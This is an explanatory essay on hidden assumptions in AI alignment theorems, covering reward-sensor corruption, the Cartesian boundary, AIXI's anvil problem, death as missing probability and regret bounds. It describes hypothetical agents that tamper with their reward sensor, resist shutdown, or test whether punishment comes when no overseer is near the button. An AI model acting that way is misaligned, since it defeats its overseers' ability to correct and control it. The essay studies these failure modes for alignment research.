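# Hidden assumptions in AI alignment theorems: results that hold in the model but not in the world

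## What an alignment theorem says and where its assumptions sit

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial agents do what people intend them to do. Most research on it is experimental, which means training a system, testing it, and looking into what went wrong. A smaller part is mathematical. Researchers describe an agent and its surroundings in a simplified formal model, then prove that any agent meeting certain conditions will behave safely, or unsafely, in that model. Such a result is an alignment theorem. In some of these theorems, a machine lets people switch it off, or learns its task without ruinous mistakes. In others, a wide class of agents resists shutdown or interferes with its own reward.

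Proofs attract researchers because they cover every case in the model, not only the cases somebody tested. But every alignment theorem has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantee holds". If an assumption fails in the world, the guarantee may still hold for some other reason or it may fail badly, and we can't tell which from the theorem.

In the discussion under the online post *why theorems a brief defence*, one participant gives an alignment theorem the form "X implies this system is existentially safe", meaning that the system will not cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The participant adds that such a theorem is most useful when people are much more confident in X than they already were in the system's safety. Another participant would happily turn on a machine that is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true (every even number above two is the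 sum of two primes), even without a proof of the conjecture. That makes sense, because an unproved X can still be far more credible than an unsupported judgement that a powerful machine is harmless.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) gives an example from outside AI. On October 5, 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet attack because its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the system's designers had not foreseen. Smith thinks a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the alarm. Such a proof compares two formal descriptions, the program and a specification of what it should do. Engineers write both in terms of the same model of the world, and if that model leaves out the moon, the two can still agree perfectly. Smith wants computer scientists to call this result "relative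 consistency" instead of "correctness".

### A cleaning robot and its theorem

The standard set-up comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. It divides the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent picks an action from a list called the action set, then receives an observation and a reward from the environment.

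A robot cleans a flat with a kitchen, a hall and a bathroom. It starts in the hall and makes ten moves. At each move it can go to any room or stay where it is, and it then observes which room it is in. Its reward is 0.8 in the kitchen, where most of the dirt collects, 0.5 in the hall and 0.2 in the bathroom. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's next action for every history of what it has done and observed. Two examples are "go to the kitchen and stay there" and "alternate between hall and bathroom". The expected reward of a policy is the total reward the robot collects by following it, averaged over any randomness in the environment.

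Any agent that maximises expected reward in this flat goes straight to the kitchen and stays there. The proof of this small theorem is short. No move earns more than 0.8, so no policy can collect more than 8 in ten moves. The kitchen is one move from the hall, so going there and staying collects the full 8. Any policy that spends a move elsewhere collects less. If the owner cares most about a clean kitchen, the theorem guarantees good behaviour.

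### Premises, definitions and symbols

An assumption can sit in a stated premise, in a definition, or in the reading of a symbol.

Assumptions stated as premises are the easiest to check. The robot theorem's two premises are that the agent maximises expected reward and that every move succeeds, and anyone can compare these with a real robot and real doors. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), on why AI systems promise to follow instructions about how to work and then do not, has an appendix that lists each assumption beside the theorem that uses it. One assumption is that the reward during training depends only on the text the system produces. A developer who also scores the log of what the system did breaks that assumption, and the appendix states that the theorem does not bound such reward signals. One premise in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues,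 2017) is what the paper calls an easy environment, in which, among other things, the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in any state. The paper acknowledges that agents typically lack that much control outside toy problems.

Assumptions in definitions are harder to spot, because a definition does not look like a claim. In the flat, each room has one reward, so the bathroom yields the same number on every visit and the model cannot describe a sensor that breaks on the fifth move. It also cannot describe a sensor that always misreads the bathroom, because the same number represents both what the robot receives and what the owner wants. The proof therefore depends on a working sensor but never mentions one. This is a hidden assumption, meaning a condition that the proof needs and that is in the model's definitions but missing from the list of premises.

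Everitt and colleagues bring this one into the open. They imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. To describe the case they need two quantities, the true reward, which the designers meant the robot to receive, and the observed reward, which reaches it. A corruption function C connects them: in state s,

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s)).

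C_s turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged where the sensor works. A theorem can now assume that at most q of the states outside a known safe set have corrupt rewards. Setting q to zero brings back the old model, but the assumption is now explicit, so a reader can ask what happens when q is one.

Much smaller definitions cause the same trouble. Smith describes a specification for a program that takes a number C and returns A and B such that A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C provably meets this specification, though nobody wanted such a program. *Lean Atlas* (2026), a paper on computer-checked proofs in the language Lean, gives an example from arithmetic. An AI translating "3/2 = 1.5" may not specify the type of number. Lean then treats the numbers as whole and rounds the division down, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1, which is provable. The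 checker confirms the proof, but a person still has to read the definitions.

The remaining assumptions lie outside the mathematics and concern how its symbols relate to the world. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, list four conditions that a safety proof depends on but does not establish. The checker must accept only genuine proofs, the underlying theory must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the "schema" must fit the deployed system. The schema specifies which fact about the world each symbol represents. It is not a premise of the proof, and no derivation can show that it is wrong, so someone has to compare the model with the real system.

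Suppose the robot asks its owner before entering a room, and the model contains a variable H, with values yes and no, called "the human's choice". (The off-switch game, in which a machine may leave a decision to a person, needs a variable like this.) In the flat, H is a signal from a button, which the owner may press after some thought, a toddler may press, or the robot may bump into. These signals are all the same in the mathematics, where only the label makes H a human's choice.

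The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against such labels in 1976. As quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he objects to researchers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and advises them to call it "G0034" and see whether they can still convince anyone that it understands. *Truly Part of You* gives his other example, a program that links HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. The link looks much more dubious when STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073. Renaming H to G0034 would leave every line of the robot's proof intact but remove the reason for calling it a result about human oversight.

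### Five assumptions on the diagram

Capitals mark the parts of the set-up that carry an assumption:

```
     AGENT              BOUNDARY             ENVIRONMENT
+--------------+            |            +------------------+
|  policy      | ----- ACTION SET -----> |  rooms, doors    |
|              |            |            |                  |
|  HYPOTHESES  | <---- observation ----- |  OVERSEER        |
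|              |            |            |                  |
|              | <---- REWARD SIGNAL --- |                  |
+--------------+            |            +------------------+
```

A fixed line, which researchers call the Cartesian boundary, separates the agent from its environment, and only actions, observations and rewards cross it. The boundary need not follow the robot's casing. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts motors and sensors on the environment's side and gives the rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside the boundary. The agent may still know a great deal about what lies outside. In the flat, the robot's decision-making lies inside the boundary, so a burst pipe can soak the floor but cannot damage the policy. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, has the same boundary.

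**Reward signal.** The same chapter always treats the computation of reward as external to the agent, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a modeling convention, and it does not stop a robot with an arm from reaching its own reward sensor.

The **overseer** sets the rewards, approves the robot's proposals, or demonstrates how to clean. Theorems usually need this person to judge correctly, or to err in a way the model describes. Everitt and colleagues point out that a supervisor "may be deceived or inappropriately influenced".

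The modeller chooses the action set, the list of moves available to the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a can-collecting robot that may search, wait or recharge, but leaves recharging off the list when the battery is high because it would always be foolish then. That omission is harmless, but a proof that a robot never unplugs its sensor is of little use if unplugging was never on the list. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) observes that traditional models also assume the decision maker knows every available action, whereas someone playing a video game may not.

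**Hypotheses.** The robot in the small theorem knows the whole flat in advance. Most theorems about learning instead concern an agent that starts with a range of possible environments and narrows it down. They commonly assume realizability, which means that the range includes the true environment. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) examines how this range affects an agent that may misbehave and risk being caught. The agent's long-run behaviour depends on which probabilities of being caught its internal model allows, and on a critical threshold that the environment sets. If the model allows only probabilities below the threshold, no amount of evidence will change the agent's conduct, however high the true probability of being caught.

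### Errors that shift a result and errors that reverse it

Every model makes some false assumptions, so finding one does not by itself discredit a theorem. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, the economist Robert Solow calls an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and says that crucial assumptions should be reasonably realistic. Whether an assumption is crucial depends on the question. In Solow's example, transport costs were negligible for Ricardo's theory of trade but vital for von Thünen.

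Suppose the kitchen door in the flat sticks one time in ten, so the premise that every move succeeds is false. The best policy is still to head for the kitchen and try again if the door sticks, and its expected reward drops only from 8 to about 7.97.

Now suppose that the shower short-circuits the sensor, so that it reads 1 in the bathroom. A robot that maximises observed reward goes straight to the bathroom and stays there. It observes a total of 10 but collects a true total of 2, the lowest possible. The earlier proof still works with "bathroom" in place of "kitchen" and 1 in place of 0.8, but it now shows that the robot will choose the worst policy.

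The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it does harm. If the faulty sensor reads 0.75 in the bathroom, where the true value is 0.2, the robot stays in the kitchen and nothing is lost. If it reads 0.81, the robot moves to the bathroom for good. Methods that infer what a person wants from what the person does need a model of how wants lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a very mild error in that model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

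*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies a robot that learns from a person's choices by treating each as roughly the best of the options available. The robot may be wrong about what those options were. Some of these mistakes neither help nor hurt on average, while others lead the robot to believe the opposite of what it should. For example, if the owner sends the cleaning robot to the hall because the kitchen is locked, and the robot thinks the kitchen was an option, it will infer that she values the hall more than the kitchen.

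There is reason to expect reversals to be common when the agent is a powerful optimiser, because an error in the model matters once it makes some bad option look best, and an optimiser searches for whatever looks best. Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* makes this point about models that treat a phenomenon as closed off from the rest of the world, where strong optimisation would exploit whatever channels the model left out. Side-channel attacks in computer security work this way, using details that formal descriptions generally omit, such as a processor's power consumption.

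A participant in the discussion under *why theorems a brief defence* tells a story of such a reversal. A team has a machine-checked proof that its training process will produce an AI that accepts correction. The proof models training as a smooth flow, using differential equations. Real training moves in steps of finite size, and at a point where the path could fall to either side, a step carries the system to the wrong side. Another participant replies that if reality violates a theorem's preconditions, the theorist chose ones that were too restrictive, and should start from minimal preconditions and test them as the theory grows. That is good advice for preconditions the theorist has listed, but in the story smoothness could easily have gone unlisted, because it came in with the choice of equations.

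Making no assumptions doesn't solve the problem either. Everitt and colleagues measure a policy by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment. They prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any policy can have. Their robot might avoid the shower in case its high reading there is corrupt, and bake cakes instead, but the cake reading might be the corrupt one and the shower reading correct.

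## An agent outside its world: AIXI and the anvil

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an agent that assumes almost nothing about its environment except that a computer program could generate it. Nobody can build AIXI, because its calculations never finish, but researchers use it as a standard for what a perfectly general learner would do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes the surrounding theory, Universal AI, as theoretically well understood and as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

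AIXI nevertheless makes the strong assumption that its environment can affect it only by sending it percepts, because the theory defines an environment as a program that turns actions into percepts. Critics object that a robot running AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, because it has no way to expect that its own thinking will stop. Theorems from 2016 refute part of this objection and support another part.

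### The formula term by term

At each step t the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. AIXI's hypotheses are programs. A universal computer U runs a program p, which reads the agent's actions one at a time and must print $e_t$ before it reads the next action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the weight of a run of percepts, up to a constant factor, as

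$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum covers every program that prints exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when it reads the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts for 1/1,024 and each further bit halves the weight. This weighting makes AIXI prefer simple explanations. AIXI learns by permanently dropping from the sum any program that gets a percept wrong.

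AIXI then chooses the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

Here m is the last step the agent plans for. Other versions have no last step and give later rewards less weight. Each sum averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each max picks the best next action given those percepts.

The cleaning robot shows the effect of this alternation. Suppose only two programs fit everything it has seen. Both predict a reward of 0.8 a move in the kitchen, but a 10-bit program predicts 0.2 in the bathroom and a 12-bit program predicts 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so its probability is 0.8 and the longer program's is 0.2. A first visit to the bathroom earns 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 on average. After that the robot knows which program is right and spends its remaining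 moves in the better room, for an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84 a move. With ten moves left, checking the bathroom is worth 0.36 + 9 × 0.84 = 7.92 and staying in the kitchen is worth 8, so the robot stays in the kitchen. With twenty moves left, checking is worth 16.32 and staying is worth 16, so it checks the bathroom. The formula needs no separate rule for exploring, because AIXI explores whenever the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it.

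Most of what researchers have proved for this construction concerns prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites Hutter's result that, for a fixed computable sequence of bits, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses a counterpart for AIXI throughout. If the true environment is computable and is certain to answer every action with a percept, AIXI's predictions along the sequence of actions it takes converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, but its predictions about actions it never tries may not.

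AIXI is optimal by its own measure, meaning that no other policy collects more expected reward when averaged over environments with AIXI's weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the optimal Bayesian agent for all "lower semicomputable" environments, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below without ever establishing how close it is. The optimality follows almost directly from AIXI's definition. It applies to the real world only if the real world is one of these environments, which is the realizability assumption.

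### Programs that read actions and print percepts

In the first formula, the program p only reads actions and prints percepts, so it has no way to write into the agent's memory or change how the agent chooses. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a dualist whose policy is "fixed and not overwritten" by events in the environment. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without thinking that the game is simulating him.

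The second formula uses this assumption at every max after the first. The value of 0.84 a move in the bathroom example came from the robot comparing the two rooms after its visit and going to the better one. If a burst pipe in the bathroom shorts out its processor, the robot can't make that comparison. The calculation assumes that whatever happens at step t, an agent with an intact memory will be running the same formula at step t + 1. Nobody lists this as a premise because nothing in the model could make it false.

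A separate obstacle is that AIXI is not itself lower semicomputable, so its list of environments includes neither AIXI nor any world that contains a machine running it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes this point about two AIXI agents that meet. Each is part of the other's environment, so neither has a true hypothesis about its environment. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, has a similar problem. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per move, but running it takes roughly t × 2^l steps per move. With l at 1,000, that is more than 10^300 times the limit of t, so AIXItl cannot consider a copy of itself. A wider class of hypotheses can remove this obstacle, as in reflective versions of AIXI, but the assumption in the later max operators is a separate problem.

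In *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Nate Soares considers breaking the boundary by hand, connecting AIXItl's output channel to its own source code so that its actions can change the code. He points out that the result is no longer AIXItl. A commenter agrees but adds that the machine would be AIXItl for one step. In that step it would wrongly assume that its output cannot change its code, and it would very probably replace itself with something useless.

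### The anvil

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that the boundary makes AIXI unsuitable even as an ideal. He takes the core of the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky and adds arguments of his own.

Suppose a robot is controlled by a computer powerful enough to run AIXI. The robot has an anvil within reach, but it has never seen an anvil land on its computer. To decide whether to drop the anvil there, AIXI works out which percepts its programs would print afterwards. Bensinger guesses that AIXI will probably predict more laboratory if the robot has spent its life in one, and that it may predict a clearer view with the camera out of the way if it has learned that grit on the lens spoils its view. Bensinger also guesses that it may predict lifting heavier objects without a clumsy body. AIXI cannot predict that the process now doing the predicting will end, because its programs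 describe only the inputs to that process, even though the computer running it is an object in the room.

If AIXI gives enough weight to programs that output high rewards after the anvil lands, it drops the anvil for the same reason that the cleaning robot looked into the bathroom with twenty moves left.

Bensinger thinks an agent with this boundary, which he calls a Cartesian agent, will fail to foresee partial damage and upgrades as well as death, the most vivid case. Even if it models its hardware accurately, it will still predict that its future actions will come from updating on its present memories.

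### Patches and replies

Bensinger presents the repairs as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia first proposes scanning the machine's transistors and feeding their states to AIXI as input, until it knows exactly how its calculations correspond to its body. Bensinger replies that AIXI would then predict the scanner's readings very well, but its formula would still treat its later choices as unaffected by anything the scanner detects.

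Xia next suggests using rewards to teach AIXI to avoid danger. A trainer could lower the reward a little when the robot begins to lift the anvil, or raise it step by step as the robot backs away from a volcano. Trainers could also make small, reversible changes to the hardware, such as slowing an arm by putting a magnet near a fuse, until AIXI has learned how its parts work. Xia adds that AIXI forecasts its percepts with a Solomonoff predictor, which generalises better than anything else could. Once AIXI has learned that approaching each of eight deadly things lowers its reward, it should therefore be able to recognise a ninth.

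Bensinger has several answers. The robot learns what its trainers think is deadly, so it has no reason to fear an exotic danger that it predicts they will not notice. Small, brief punishments do not teach it to fear an endless run of zeros, and if it suspects there is a large reward at the foot of a cliff, it may jump to find out. The punishment for going near the cliff would have to be about as large as all the reward the robot could ever expect, and fear of that punishment might then govern everything it does. Xia suggests infinite punishment but withdraws the idea, since even the tiniest chance of an infinite loss would outweigh every other consideration. AIXI will also notice that punishment comes when a hand moves towards a button, and will test what happens when nobody is near the button. Keeping the robot away from every cliff also fails if its job is to rescue climbers.

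The remaining patches change what AIXI predicts. Some versions of AIXI ignore rewards after a fixed date, which Xia suggests is equivalent to expecting to die then. But the programmer sets that date in advance, and an accident can happen earlier. Xia also proposes deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after signs of imminent death. Bensinger says this would require listing every pattern of pixels a camera might record just before death. Xia's other suggestion is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger thinks this false belief would either spread to other matters or fail under testing, and that if it were frightening enough to prevent testing, the agent would be unpredictable in other situations.

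Xia's last proposal is the most direct. AIXI's programs print 0s and 1s, so the proposal adds a third symbol, 2, that means DEATH, and removes any program that prints anything other than 2 after a 2. An alternative is to allow programs that halt. Both changes are easy to define.

Bensinger replies that a program that prints everything AIXI has seen and then halts needs a rule for when to halt, which makes the program longer. AIXI has never seen that rule at work, so he expects at least one shorter program to print the same history and then carry on. Xia points out that a predictor shown 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will forecast 2 and then an endless run of zeros. Bensinger answers that a robot's real history is much less orderly, and that every run of zeros and every punishment in it has ended. He compares AIXI predicting its own death to a person who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast,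 and who must now estimate the probability that the universe will cease to exist at the next attempt.

The reply is persuasive if stopping is an extra rule added to a program that would otherwise continue, but it need not be. Consider a program that simulates the physics of the flat, looks for the robot's camera at each step, and prints whatever the camera records. Once the anvil has crushed the camera, the search may go on for ever without printing anything more, and the program needs no extra bits for this. A commenter called Cyan makes a similar point under Bensinger's post. If a program makes an exception for the lump of matter running AIXI, so that AIXI's experiences continue after the lump is smashed, it has to describe that exception, which makes it longer. Another commenter answers that every program AIXI takes seriously must single out that lump anyway, to read off its percepts.

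The shortest program after the anvil therefore depends on details that the verbal argument does not settle, including the choice of the universal computer U. A different U changes program lengths, and so the number of prediction errors, by at most a constant. That is reassuring for a predictor that survives its errors, but a single error with an anvil may destroy a robot.

### Missing probability as death

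AIXI's mixture already includes silent programs. Suppose that after some action, programs with 70% of the weight print "kitchen", programs with 20% print "hall", and the remaining 10% go on computing without printing anything. The probabilities of the percepts then sum to 0.9. A distribution whose probabilities sum to less than 1 is called a semimeasure. Nobody can remove the silent programs in advance, because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will stop printing.

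Martin and colleagues propose reading the missing 10% as the probability that the agent dies at that step. Without a percept, the agent has no complete history from which to choose its next action, so the interaction stops.

They compare this with a more familiar definition, in which death is a state that the agent enters and never leaves. From any environment with missing probability, they build a second one with an additional "death percept". This percept has exactly the missing probability, and once it occurs, it repeats at every later step with a reward of 0. Their equivalence theorem states that every policy has the same value in both environments. The proof splits the expected reward into histories without the death percept, which contribute the same in both environments, and histories that end in it, which contribute nothing because the percept's reward is 0. AIXI therefore acts as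 if death gives a reward of 0 forever, even though no designer specified that value.

The value of death stays at 0 when a designer changes the other rewards, so changing them can determine whether the agent avoids death or chooses it. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that already knows its environment's true probabilities. If all rewards are non-negative and some available action has positive value, this agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative and an action that leads to certain immediate death is available, the agent takes one.

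In the flat, ten moves in the kitchen earn 8 and an action that certainly ends the percepts earns 0, so the robot keeps cleaning. If we subtract 1 from every reward, each move earns −0.2 in the kitchen, −0.5 in the hall and −0.8 in the bathroom. The rooms rank as before, and in a model without missing probability the robot would behave as before. But ten moves in the kitchen now total −2, while ending the percepts still earns 0, the most the robot can get.

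Lowering an agent's rewards can make a risk of death attractive even if the rewards stay positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. One safely gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction, leaving the agent with nothing at that step or later. If the rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Lowering both rewards by 0.6, to 0.4 and 1.4, changes these values to 0.4 and about 0.47. The risky policy is now better because survival is worth less relative to death, which still gives 0.

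Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself into something dangerous. They admit that an agent trying to destroy itself is also a hazard. The agent seeks what its model represents as an end to its percepts, and their theorems do not cover whether smashing a particular computer would count. That depends on what AIXI has learned about the computer.

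These results reduce the question of whether AIXI can conceive of death to the size of q, the probability that its mixture gives to silence after the anvil falls. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they usually do in this theory. A robot that can count on 0.8 a move in the kitchen gains nothing by dropping the anvil if q is above 0.2, because even a reward of 1 at every later move would not make up for the chance of silence. Now suppose that q is 0.01 and that, if silence does not follow, there is a 30% chance that the blow leads to a reward of 1 a move and a 70% chance that the kitchen is still available. Dropping the anvil is then worth about 0.99 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.85 a move, so the robot drops it.

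### What surviving teaches

To show how q changes as AIXI gains experience, Martin and colleagues compare two hypotheses. The first is the true environment, which sometimes kills the agent. The second is the same environment with the missing probability spread proportionally over the remaining percepts, so that it never kills. On any history the agent can have, the weight of the deadly hypothesis relative to the safe one never rises, and it falls each time the agent survives a step that might have killed it. Only the agent's death could favor the deadly hypothesis, and the agent learns nothing from its own death.

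If an agent gives even odds to a safe world and to an otherwise identical world that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step, each step it survives multiplies the relative weight of the deadly world by 0.9.

| Steps survived | Probability of the deadly world | Estimated risk at the next step | Chance of surviving this long in the deadly world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6% | 34.9% |
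| 20 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

After 50 steps the ratio is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. If the world is deadly, the agent now estimates the risk of the next step at 0.05%, when the true risk is 10%.

If the true environment is computable and sometimes kills, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step, given the actions it takes, provably goes to 0 in the limit, whatever the true risk. This theorem supports Bensinger's complaint that AIXI comes to expect unending experience, but the agent in the table is not reasoning badly. If the prior odds are right, about 199 of every 200 agents that survive 50 steps are in the safe world, and only about one in 200 agents in the deadly world survives that long. The result also doesn't depend on the Cartesian boundary. Any Bayesian learner that weighs these two hypotheses only on its own survival would update the same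 way, even if it knew that it ran on a computer.

The limit also covers only the actions the agent takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an environment with a safe action and an action that amounts to jumping off a cliff, which is certain to kill. A robot that starts with enough fear of the cliff never jumps. Everything it observes is then equally consistent with the jump being deadly or harmless, so its fear never weakens. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". An anvil is more like the cliff than like a background hazard. If q starts high enough to keep the robot from dropping the anvil, q will not fall as the robot goes on living safely. But if the robot survives many smaller risks, it grows steadily more confident that such things are harmless.

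All of this assumes that missing probability means death. Wyeth and Hutter, in their paper on ignorance, write that they know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match an actual chance of dying. They find it equally natural to say that some of the programs have failed to predict and that AIXI is ignorant about that share. Another common treatment, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, ignores the programs that make no prediction and scales the others up to a total of 1. In the example above, 70% and 20% become about 78% and 22%, and the agent gives death no probability. The programs and the observations are the same in each case, so "death" is a label for the missing probability, much as "the human's choice" was a label for the signal from a button.

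### What the specialists replied

Three AIXI specialists commented on Bensinger's argument, and he posted their comments anonymously. One saw no real distinction between an end to all observations and a fixed observation, such as "black", with a fixed reward. AIXI's list already contains programs that behave that way. Another pointed out that the list also contains programs whose output is finite. He put the prior probability of dying at step t at about 2^−K(t), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints t. He thought that suitable experience could bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1, but said that this deserved a formal proof or disproof. Years later, Cole Wyeth made a similar point under Bensinger's post. He wrote that the probability of silence does eventually approach zero, but that nothing prevents silence from being the most plausible hypothesis in some situations.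 The specialists are right on this point, and Bensinger's original claim is too strong. The post *responses to all criticisms of aixi* also faults his discussion of death for leaving out programs that never halt but stop producing percepts.

The specialists also argued that AIXI can learn the effects of tampering, provided that the change is computable. Suppose that after step 718 a fault makes the robot's left arm move whenever AIXI chooses the right. AIXI will see the wrong arm move, and it can learn this regularity like any other, because a program can describe an environment in which right means left after step 718.

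One extension of AIXI makes this reply precise. The agent recalculates what it would have chosen at each past step and compares those choices with what it saw its body do. If a computable fault garbles the agent's actions on their way out, the extended agent provably receives every sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI would in an environment with the fault built in. So it copes with the fault as well as AIXI copes with any other feature of the world. Engineers could then interfere with the machine in small, reversible ways, from which it might infer that a falling anvil would interfere permanently. But the theorem tacitly assumes that the fault acts on an action only after the formula has produced it, leaving intact the agent's record of its percepts and its recalculation of past choices, and an anvil could disrupt both.

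Wyeth reports in his comment that Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice. An agent that writes on paper sees its own hand and the words appearing, and so builds a model of its own hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its choices. *responses to all criticisms of aixi* adds that people were dualists for thousands of years before materialism became common, and they mostly survived, with help from pain, which evolution supplied.

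Bensinger had argued that some better design must exist because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. Cyan made the most awkward reply for Bensinger, saying that this kind of mistake would long since have maimed or killed Cyan's own children if their parents had not taken precautions and watched them. Bensinger accepted this. He said that a design that represents itself as part of the world may be necessary but not sufficient, and that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death and later arrived at one.

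He still distinguished two kinds of error. A newborn that has never seen anything dangerous errs for lack of data, as any learner would. AIXI, he argued, also errs because its starting assumptions are false, and more data will not correct them. An adult who sees other people die concludes that he will die too, because he counts himself as one of them. AIXI cannot make this inference because it does not appear in any of its own hypotheses.

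Two commenters tested this with thought experiments. In one, several AIXItl machines share a room with mirrors and can read each other's inputs. When an anvil crushes one of them and its inputs turn to garbage, the others might infer that anvils would do the same to them. The objection was that the survivors observe a twin's death only as another percept. In the other, a single AIXI agent runs on machines in several cities that share their data. Whenever somebody destroys a machine, the agent loses its sensors and actuators in that city. It can learn this rule as it learns any other, and the boundary doesn't stop it from extending the rule to the last machine. This seems the stronger example, because the evidence arrives in a form that AIXI's programs can describe. It shows that an agent can learn to avoid destruction without any concept of itself, as long as it survives long enough to learn.

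### What is left of the anvil argument

AIXI does have hypotheses about death. Martin and colleagues proved that its mixture includes programs that fall silent and that it values silence at 0. It is not a theorem that AIXI will drop the anvil. With non-negative rewards, whether it does depends on q, and neither Bensinger's argument about program length nor the specialists' replies determine how large q is for any actual robot.

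The anvil problem remains in a literal sense, because no program on AIXI's list can represent an event changing the calculation by which AIXI later chooses its actions. For many events this makes little practical difference, since some program on the list predicts the same consequences. For example, a program that ignores every action after the anvil falls and keeps printing "black" with a reward of 0 is as useful for planning as a true description would be.

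While the robot runs normally, a program that reads AIXI's actions from the input channel predicts everything that a full physical account of the robot's computer would, and it is shorter. AIXI therefore never learns from undisturbed experience that its choices depend on the computer. *responses to all criticisms of aixi* relies on this fact to show that AIXI will not come to think its actions useless. For the same reason, any fear of the anvil has to come from the choice of U, from trainers who interfere with the machine without destroying it, or from watching similar machines break.

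A computable agent such as AIXItl finds upgrades to itself harder to predict than damage. It can often foresee what a weaker version of itself would do, because that version may fit within its limits, but a stronger version does not. *responses to all criticisms of aixi* largely concedes that AIXI does not improve its own code, arguing that a specification of optimal intelligence does not need to. That answer works for the ideal agent, but a physical machine that only approximates AIXI does need to improve its code.

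AIXI's optimality theorems compare policies that all keep choosing actions for as long as percepts arrive. A robot with a damaged processor no longer follows the optimal policy, so the theorems don't cover it. To apply them to a physical machine, a designer has to add a premise: either that nothing the machine can do, and nothing that can happen to it, will alter its processor or memory, or that its mixture already gives such actions a high enough q before it first has a chance to take one.

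## Learning guarantees that assume a known range of worlds and no fatal mistakes

AIXI's optimality theorem concerns an average over environments, so AIXI may do very badly in any particular one. Learning theorists usually want a guarantee for every environment in a given class, and they state it in terms of regret. Over N rounds,

$$\text{regret}(N) = N \cdot V^* - \text{expected total reward},$$

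where V* is the average reward per round of the best policy for that environment, which the learner does not know at the start. The typical theorem shows that regret grows more slowly than N. Average regret per round then goes to zero, so the learner ends up doing almost as well as if it had known the environment all along.

The standard example is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes a well-known algorithm for it. The algorithm takes each machine's average payout so far, adds a margin that shrinks as the machine is played more, and plays the machine with the highest total. Each play is either a good one or helps correct an estimate that was too high. With K machines and payouts between −1 and 1, regret over N rounds is at most 8√(KN ln N) + 3K. For three machines, the bound is about 0.05 per round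 over a million rounds and 0.006 over a hundred million.

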